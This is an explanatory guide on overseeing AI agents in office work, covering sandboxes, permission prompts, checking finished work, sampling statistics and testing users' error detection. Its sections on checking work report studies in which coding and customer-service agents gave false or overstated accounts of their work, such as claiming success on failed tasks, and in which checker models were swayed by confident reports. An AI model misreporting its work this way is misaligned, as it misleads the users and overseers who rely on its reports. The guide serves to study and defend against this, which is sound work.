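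Even so, Yan's participants blocked far more unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and unwanted actions were much more common. We can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered more, but plain descriptions are easy to provide. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and how. "Permanently delete 212 files from Reports/Drafts; no backup exists" is much easier to judge than "Run tidy.py". The harness should get the number and location from the files themselves, because a description written by the agent may repeat the misunderstanding behind the action.

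*Automatic screening* uses a second model to block or refer actions that look dangerous. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. It stopped 89 percent of the commands in the tester experiment, but it can still let harmful commands through.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which the agent can reach only the files and network connections the deployer has provided. Inside it, the agent can work without permission prompts, and safety does not depend on the user paying attention. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and access to the network or the surrounding computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't prevent unwanted changes to the files inside it. The agent can still destroy a file whose only copy is there, and the user has to check the finished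 work before copying it out.

For most office work, it is best to run the agent in a sandbox with copies of the files and prompt the user only when the agent needs to affect something outside it. But those prompts should not be the only protection against serious damage. If the testers' results applied, cutting the number of prompts from hundreds to a handful might raise the chance of stopping a dangerous action from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so about five in six would still go ahead. An agent that prepares supplier payments, for example, should therefore be unable to send them.

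## Checking finished work

Someone has to decide whether an agent's work is good enough before anyone copies it out of a sandbox. By then the agent has stopped and reported that it is done. People have usually found the errors that trigger a warning already, so most of the remaining errors are ones that produce no warning.

### How often people miss a silent defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six small programming tasks, such as totalling members' charges and refunds. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they handed it over, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

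The researchers controlled what the agent produced in six tasks. In two tasks, its code was correct. In two others, the code contained an error that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that broke a requirement in the written brief.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a deployer learns very little by asking users whether they are sure.

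The result varied widely with the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes when one began exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks. The 39 percent is an average over six defects the researchers chose, and another set could have given a very different figure. The tasks were also short, and nothing depended on them. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

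Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer average includes time spent repairing the defect, so participants who missed it would not necessarily have caught it with five more minutes.

### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the participants' messages, test inputs and edits to find where each attempt failed.

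| Where the attempt ended | Misses |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| The participant tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the defect, but he or she did not recognise it | 5 |
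| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of the misses, no one had tested a specific risk. In the charges task, the faulty code treated a refund like a cancelled charge and ignored it. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error, and even a test with a cancelled charge would have passed. Finding the error required a test with a refund, such as checking that a charge followed by an equal refund leaves a balance of zero.

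Participants had the most difficulty choosing a test that could expose the defect. When they ran such a test, they went on to fix the defect in 26 of 35 cases.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. In the second half, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about 91 percent of the time in both halves, but they recognised the defect in 54 percent of cases in the second half, up from 31 percent in the first. Some of this improvement may have come from practice rather than feedback.

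### What people accept in place of evidence

People who accept bad work usually have a reason for accepting it, but that reason would have looked the same if the work had been good.

One such reason is *fluent output*. A colleague who gets the facts wrong often leaves other signs of haste, whereas a model can produce equally tidy code or prose whether it is right or wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge model-written assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence. Adding plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit. An explanation gives the reader more fluent text to agree with but does not test whether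 the assertion is correct.

*Passed tests* are better evidence, but only about what they test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user did not get the change they wanted, and more tests on the code would not have revealed this.

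That case also shows the weakness of *the agent's own summary*. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). They separately analysed 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them, and in 69 percent the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The work was often genuine. For example, one agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate in a company's private work could be higher or lower.

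Inaccurate reports from agents may be becoming a relatively more important problem as agents improve. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. These episodes became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew, and it was 23 percent over the whole period. The agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3 percent of the episodes whose resolution was visible in the log. That figure is low partly because the method would not have counted errors that an agent corrected before anyone objected.

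*Past success* has a similar effect. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking a system's work at first, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing a good job. A visible failure may briefly reverse this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) in tasks right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between.

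This contrast is striking but uncertain, because only six people contributed to the 9 percent and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Across all tasks, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure (40 percent) than before one (39 percent). The researchers call the evidence suggestive, but it gives deployers some reason not to assume that people will still be careful a month after an accident.

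### Reading the agent's record

If the summary is unreliable, the user could read the record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 people, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of every action and screenshots.

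In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. In the pizza job, one participant read in the record that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket contained two.

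Participants found the record long and repetitive, but a summary of the steps can leave out the detail that was wrong. The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished answers, some of them wrong. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different questions, so the ranking is tentative.

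People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had gone about the job sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The process may well have been reasonable, but an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

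| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change how often they were right. With so few participants, even the time saved could be due to chance. Of these differences, only the rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is hard to attribute to chance, and the evidence for it is borderline.

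The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick beside it. The study may also understate what a good display can do, because many participants repeated the task in a browser, which few people would do at work. Still, a deployer choosing a tool for reviewing agents' work should ask its vendor whether people catch more errors with it, because faster reviews and happier reviewers are not evidence that they do.

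### A checking procedure

The steps below address where participants in these studies went wrong, though nobody has tested the steps together. The example continues the invented clean-up job, in which a manager asked an agent to move old drafts, except those on a keep-list, into a "To delete" folder. The agent now reports that it has moved 38 files and left the listed ones alone.

1. *Return to the original request before reading the report.* Write down what must be true if the job is done, including what must not have changed. Standards tend to slip once there is something to look at. In the study with the tuna recipes, one participant had asked for all of them, noticed that one of the six was missing and decided that five was "probably good enough". That may have been a fair decision, but a user should make it knowingly. The manager's list has three items: the other drafts are in the new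 folder, the listed files are where they were, and nothing else has moved.

2. *Choose a test that would fail if the work were wrong.* Opening the "To delete" folder and seeing drafts in it proves little, because it would contain drafts even if the agent had ignored the keep-list. Searching that folder for the listed files is a real test. Unusual cases are a good place to look. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* involved refunds, records that arrived out of order, a member who attended two classes, and tags that differed only in their capital letters. One participant noticed that the supplied example contained no such tags, tried some and exposed the defect. Writing down the expected result first should make a wrong one easier to recognise.

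3. *Inspect what changed, not the report.* Look in the folder, the shopping basket or the live website, and make sure it is the right version. Then compare it with a copy from before the job, including the parts that the agent had no reason to touch. The manager can compare the number of files in every other folder with a list she made beforehand.

4. *Spend the time where a mistake would cost most.* People drift towards what is easy to check. Participants who used the new display often verified the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. For the manager, a draft left behind costs nothing, but a file on the keep-list may be irreplaceable once she empties the folder. She should look for every listed file and only glance at the rest.

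Comparing the parts that should be unchanged matters most in long documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the best models at the time, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content by the end, though newer models may do better. The errors were few but severe, and a reader skimming for general quality can easily miss them. Software that highlights every difference between two versions will show all of these errors if the user has kept the earlier version.

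If a test fails, the user should find the cause before correcting the item, because the same cause may have affected other items. For example, an agent that moved one listed file may have used an outdated copy of the whole list.

The deployer, not each user, should decide which jobs get these checks. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants were free to look things up. Some always checked and others never did, and the decision depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the answer they got. If the choice is left to users, payments may go unchecked because the employees handling them trust the AI, while more suspicious colleagues verify trivial memos.

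### Asking another model to check

A second model can review a long record without tiring, but it may mistake the same things for evidence as a person would. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents claimed in simulated customer-service jobs with what the database showed. In the airline and retail jobs, agents claimed success in nearly half of all failures. Advani then asked several models whether the agent had completed the job. The best scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, because confident closing messages swayed the models. In the telecoms jobs, where a simulated user could check the state of the system, agents falsely claimed success in only 3 percent of failures. This is consistent with the advice to inspect the state, though one such setting can't prove that checking caused the difference.

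Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and a narrower question. They gave it the agent's report and the full record of the work. It found 60 percent of the unfaithful claims when simply asked whether the report contained any, and 87 percent when told to check each claim in turn against the record and look for the common types of misreporting. In the second case, 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

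This makes a model useful for deciding where a person should look first. But the model was testing whether the report matched the record, and an agent can accurately report that it has done the wrong thing, so someone still has to compare the work with the request. Asking the agent that did the work to "check it" is even weaker, and was one of the general checks that often failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

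### Checking a sample of a large job

When it is impractical to inspect 10,000 records one by one, a user can check a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a share *p* of the records contain errors. The chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If a user checks *n* random records and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

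Sixty checks without an error support the claim that under 5 percent of the records are wrong. If 5 percent were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors less than one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ is about 4.6 percent). Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

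| Random checks, all clean | Error rate is below about | Errors this still allows in 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| 60 | 5% | Up to 500 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 |

The sample has to be random, so the user can't just check the first 60 rows or examples the agent picks. It should also come from the original material. If an agent skipped 12 of 400 invoices, a user who samples from its finished spreadsheet won't see any of the missing 12.

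Finding one error in 60 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent. Correcting that one record does not improve the others, so the user should trace the cause, correct the problem throughout the batch and then draw a new sample.

Even a sample with no errors often provides too little assurance. If a user checks 60 of 10,000 supplier payments and finds no errors, hundreds of the others could still be wrong. It would take 3,000 error-free checks to support an error rate below one in 1,000, and even that rate might be too high for large payments. It is better to test every payment automatically for the most costly mistake, for instance by comparing each account number with a supplier register that the agent cannot edit.

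Samples also miss errors that concentrate in a small group. If 50 of 10,000 invoices are in a foreign currency and the agent gets all 50 wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain none of them about 74 percent of the time. The user should sample such groups separately, or check them in full if they are small.

The rule also assumes that the person checking notices every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study finds no harm. If the checker notices a fraction *d* of errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). For example, if *d* is 39 percent, the figure from the programming experiment, 60 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is under 13 percent. The user would need about 154 clean checks to support a claim of under 5 percent. Replacing a general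 look with a test that would expose the error can therefore lower the limit more than doubling the sample would.

When *n* checks find no errors, 3/*n* is a cautious upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises using it to compare or combine risks. If one agent has passed all 60 of its checks and another has passed all 300, their limits are 5 percent and 1 percent, but the limits differ only because the second agent was checked more. A clean sample is also weak evidence about next month's work if the developer has updated the model or the documents have changed.

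### When checking costs more than it saves

Dissanayake and colleagues accept the objection that a user who has to check everything might as well do the job, writing that "exhaustive review would forfeit the point of delegation". The practical question is how much checking a job needs.

A check is worth making if it costs less than the average loss it prevents, which is *q* × *d* × *L*, where *q* and *d* are the error rate and the detection rate, as before, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching one error. Suppose that one job in 50 contains an error and the check catches 60 percent of them. If a wrong payment would cost £2,000, the check saves £24 on average, which pays for 36 minutes of an employee's time at £40 an hour. If the job is an internal memo and an error would cost £20 to fix later, the check saves 24 pence on average, or about 20 seconds of that time, so it is sensible to send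 the memo unchecked. An organisation should not rely on this calculation for a loss it could not survive, because the calculation uses averages.

Skipping a check can also create extra work. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, all of which involved a misleading report that somebody noticed, dealing with the report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under six minutes.

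Some work is much quicker to check than to do. Reconciling a year of accounts may take days, but comparing the final balance with the bank's takes a minute and exposes many kinds of error. Other work can take as long to check as to do. If an agent is asked to find every contract with an automatic renewal clause, the user can be certain that it missed none only by reading them all. Sampling the contracts it left out gives some assurance, but delegating the search saves little time if missing even one would be very expensive.

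The user can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check, such as a list of every exception, or each figure beside its source document. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent's report should name the version it tested, the conditions of the test and what remains unverified. They have not measured whether such reports change what people accept. Like the ticks on the checklist, such a report would help only if the user checks at least some of it against the files.

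Users sometimes cannot think of a test that would reveal an error, because they could not have done the work themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the less experienced programmers fixed fewer silent defects but were not correspondingly less confident. If an error in such work would be serious, someone who understands it has to check the work before anyone relies on it.

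## Testing whether users are competent

Knowledge of the subject seems to be a better guide to who can check an agent's work than job title, how long someone has used agents, or how confident they sound. But it only helps a deployer choose candidates. To find out how many errors a particular person catches, the deployer has to test them.

### Who succeeds with an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely users worded their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

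The rating applies to the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

Claude also judged how each session ended. A session was a *verified success* if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. A session was *troubled* if it showed clear evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

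| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled session abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and users in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough. Having a software job mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and everyone else 29 percent.

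The study is weaker evidence about safety. A model judged both expertise and success from the same text, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. A session can also look more successful when the user misses a silent defect and writes "perfect, thanks" than when the user notices the defect and objects. And finishing the job doesn't rule out harm, since an agent can do so and still delete a colleague's files along the way.

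Each instruction from an expert also led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, though part of that difference comes from the kind of work experts do. A user who misses half as many errors per action but has the agent take twice as many actions suffers the same damage per instruction.

Researchers who planted errors also found that subject knowledge helped. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in medicine. Five physicians clearly distinguished better from worse chatbot answers, but ten laypeople rated all the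 chatbots favourably.

A deployer should therefore look first for people who know the work. Time spent using agents is a poor reason to give someone wider access, particularly since experienced users are more likely to run agents on auto-approve.

### Why the user and the product need testing together

Users can get poor results from a capable model even when they have all the facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of common medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

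| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message included only part of the necessary information, although the user had the full description. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later.

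More was lost after the chatbot gave a useful answer. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, but at most 34.5 percent of users' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly more than among the chatbots' suggestions.

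*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of this problem the "preformulation gap". In a typical medical benchmark, someone has already turned the patient's story into a clear case, but a real patient has to decide what to mention. Agent tests have the same gap when every instruction is complete.

Simulated users did not reproduce the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its scores across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. For each scenario, it nearly always chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none.

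*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that simulated players of the board game Othello matched some human patterns of conversation, but were more likely than people to give exact board positions. An agent that works well with such precise users may do worse with an office's staff. The experiments on clarifying questions also used simulated users, so they have the same weakness. Simulations can be used to find obvious faults in a product inexpensively, but they cannot be used to measure a detection rate for real people.

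Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all far behind current models. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since those models already named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given the full description. A newer model might help by asking better questions. *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by a GP who co-authored the study, says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but does not name those studies. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with real users and current models.

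The closest later work suggests that changing the product can help. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four versions that drew out more information averaged about 28 percent higher diagnostic accuracy than the one that let the user lead. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), structured agents also produced more comprehensive conversations than a minimally prompted chatbot, and users felt better prepared. Neither study shows whether people made better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the AI's diagnosis and the other study relied on clinicians' ratings and a survey.

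The chatbots in Bean's study gave advice and took no actions, so the percentages do not carry over to agents. But the study is a good reason to test real users with the product they will use. If users fail the test, a deployer may find it easier to change the product than to replace or retrain them.

### Choosing errors to plant

A seeded test, which plants known errors in an agent's work, can be built into an ordinary tool. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that subtracted one from a counter that should go up.

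Students who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones, a strong correlation (0.73). Some of this correlation is inevitable, because anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept the planted errors. But accepting wrong suggestions was only weakly correlated with how well the finished program worked (−0.17), so a manager who sees only finished work may be unable to tell who is checking the suggestions.

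The best errors to plant are ones the agent has actually made, taken from corrected work and incident reports. If the agent prepares supplier payments, a test could include the following:

| Planted error | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The same invoice appears twice under slightly different numbers | Sort the list by supplier and amount |
| One digit of an account number is wrong | Compare the account with the supplier register |
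| An invoice in the folder is missing from the list | Start from the folder and look for each invoice in the list |
| An amount in euros appears as pounds | Open the original invoice |
| The agent reports that everything matched, but two items did not | Repeat the match independently |

Test results can depend more on which errors the deployer chooses than on the user's skill. In the programming experiment, some defects were so much harder to catch than others that a deployer could make the same team look excellent or incompetent by choosing different errors. The test should cover each kind of error that could do serious harm, and the deployer should report the results for each kind separately.

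A test of whether users catch an AI's errors should not put all the errors in the hardest items. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students judged 21 images of eardrums, with invented AI diagnoses that were wrong for three of them. Participants did worse on those three images even before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and the gap grew once they had seen it. Anyone who looked only at the results with AI would blame the AI for mistakes that were partly due to difficult images. A deployer can avoid this by preparing a correct and an incorrect version of each item and giving each version to half the users.

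The supporting evidence can contain errors too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 cases each, and in some cases the model's answer or its citations were wrong. For an office agent, the equivalent would be a correct-looking total linked to the wrong invoice.

Planted errors must not cause real damage. The deployer should plant them in copies, keep a list of them, and have someone remove every missed error before a payment or message goes out.

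### Scoring catches and false alarms

A user who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the test also needs correct items. The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of correct items that the user rejects.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) used this design to test AI reviewers of scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 correct changes. The models that detected the most defects also rejected the most correct changes. The main reviewing model rejected 46 defective changes, 44 of them because of the planted defect.

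The same rule is worth applying to people. A vague "something looks off" should not count as a catch unless the user goes on to find the error. The user also has to object before the action would take effect. If a user rejects a supposedly correct item and turns out to be right, the deployer should not score the rejection as a false alarm.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a user catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct items. In a test with 20 errors and 40 correct items, she rejects 16 errors and four correct items. At work, where perhaps one item in 50 is wrong, 1,000 items contain 20 errors. She catches 16 of them but also rejects 98 of the 980 correct items, so about six out of seven rejections are mistaken. Her colleagues may soon press her to stop objecting.

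### How much a score can show

If a user catches eight of 20 planted errors, the observed detection rate is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent. The same user might normally catch fewer than a quarter of such errors, or more than half.

This interval comes from a formula called the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of planted errors, the limits are:

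(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96.

| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31–50% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |

One short test is therefore not enough to certify a user. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a user who normally catches 80 percent of errors will fail 37 percent of the time. A user who normally catches 70 percent will pass 24 percent of the time, or 56 percent of the time if the deployer allows three attempts. Deployers should combine the scores from all attempts instead of letting a retake replace the earlier score.

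A short test is more useful for a team than for an individual. Testing twenty people on five planted errors each gives 100 results, enough for a rough average. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than the table suggests, because one careless person may account for many of the misses. If the team shares the work evenly, this average is the detection rate the deployer needs to estimate damage. It doesn't show which members should have wider access.

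The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't correct for planted errors that are easier to spot than the agent's own, or for users who try harder because they know they are being tested.

### Keeping users from learning the test

In a test where every third item is wrong, people soon expect another error. One participant in the programming experiment failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the next round. This wariness is useful in training, but it makes the test score a poor guide to how carefully people check in everyday work.

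Spreading the planted errors through normal work gives a more realistic result. Two a week add up to about 100 a year, and most of what the user sees is still the agent's ordinary output. The deployer should change the errors regularly, keep practice examples out of the test, and make sure that no incidental detail, such as a different date format, gives the errors away.

Deciding how much to tell users is harder. Hutchison and colleagues did not warn their students about the wrong suggestions because a warning would have defeated the purpose, and a university ethics board approved the deception. An employer who plants errors in secret may lose the staff's trust when they find out. It seems better to tell staff that planted errors will appear occasionally, without giving dates or examples, even if this makes them somewhat more careful than usual.

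The announcement may lead a user to mistake a real error for a test. Users should therefore report every error in the same way and stop the work each time, even if they suspect a test.

### Granting access in stages

A deployer can give every user limited access at first and widen it as evidence of their competence accumulates. Nobody appears to have tested this approach with users of AI agents, so the stages and thresholds here are only a starting point.

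| Stage | What the agent may do | What the user must show to reach this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read selected files and draft suggestions | Knowledge of the work, and the ability to stop the agent |
| 2 | Change copies, which the user checks before anyone uses them | Safe results in a practical exercise |
| 3 | Change live files in one folder, with a backup the agent cannot reach | A detection rate whose lower limit is above 70 percent, with a tolerable number of false alarms |

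The practical exercise covers jobs that a seeded test leaves out. The deployer might copy part of a shared drive, include several folders with similar names and a colleague's file that must not move, and ask the user to have the agent archive last year's drafts. The score should depend on what happened to the files, not on how well the instruction was written. Running the same instruction several times on fresh copies helps show whether the instruction was clear or the agent made a lucky guess.

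Testing for stage 3 takes patience because a good user will often fail when few errors have been planted. To put the lower limit above 70 percent, a user must catch 19 of 20 planted errors, and someone who normally catches 90 percent would do that only 39 percent of the time. With 100 planted errors, 79 catches are enough, and the same user is almost certain to pass.

However, collecting 100 results at two a week takes about a year, and the developer may replace the model in the meantime. Earlier results are still relevant if the new version makes similar errors. If it doesn't, the deployer should plant the new kinds of error and treat the old score with caution. The deployer should also move a user back a stage after a run of misses, at least until it finds out why they happened.

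Testing also takes time. If a sitting has 60 items and each takes three minutes to check, 50 users need 150 hours, plus the time spent preparing the items. Users held at an early stage may get around the restriction by borrowing a colleague's account. Those who pass may think they no longer need to check the agent's work, and managers may use scores for discipline, which encourages people to reject anything doubtful.

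Testing users is easiest to justify where their judgment is the main safeguard and many people do similar work. A firm with three users may benefit more from having the agent work only on copies and a second person check the important results than from testing. Even a perfect score should not qualify a user to authorize actions whose errors they cannot see or stop in time.

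## Training users and keeping their skills

Deployers whose users miss too many errors often consider training first because it requires no change to the product. Most courses end with a quiz or a satisfaction form, but neither shows whether people catch more errors afterwards. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, 141 people who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But someone can feel more literate and still approve a payment to the wrong account. Training makes an agent safer only if people catch more errors or act differently, such as by testing a result before accepting it.

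### Trained people still follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

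Doctors who received only correct suggestions scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the suggestions, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of each group did.

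The trial shows that even a fairly long course leaves people vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, and untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

Similarly, training people to write better prompts may not stop an AI assistant from repeating their mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on prompting. For some participants, the lesson focused on models' tendency to agree with the user. After the lessons, the assistant copied users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. But it still repeated some of their errors, and when it did, the final rankings were worse. An agent's user can cause the same problem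 by including a mistaken assumption in an instruction and then taking the agent's agreement as confirmation.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports less automation bias at the United States Military Academy than among the general public, and suggests that military training can reduce it. But the academy selects its students, so the difference may have existed before they arrived.

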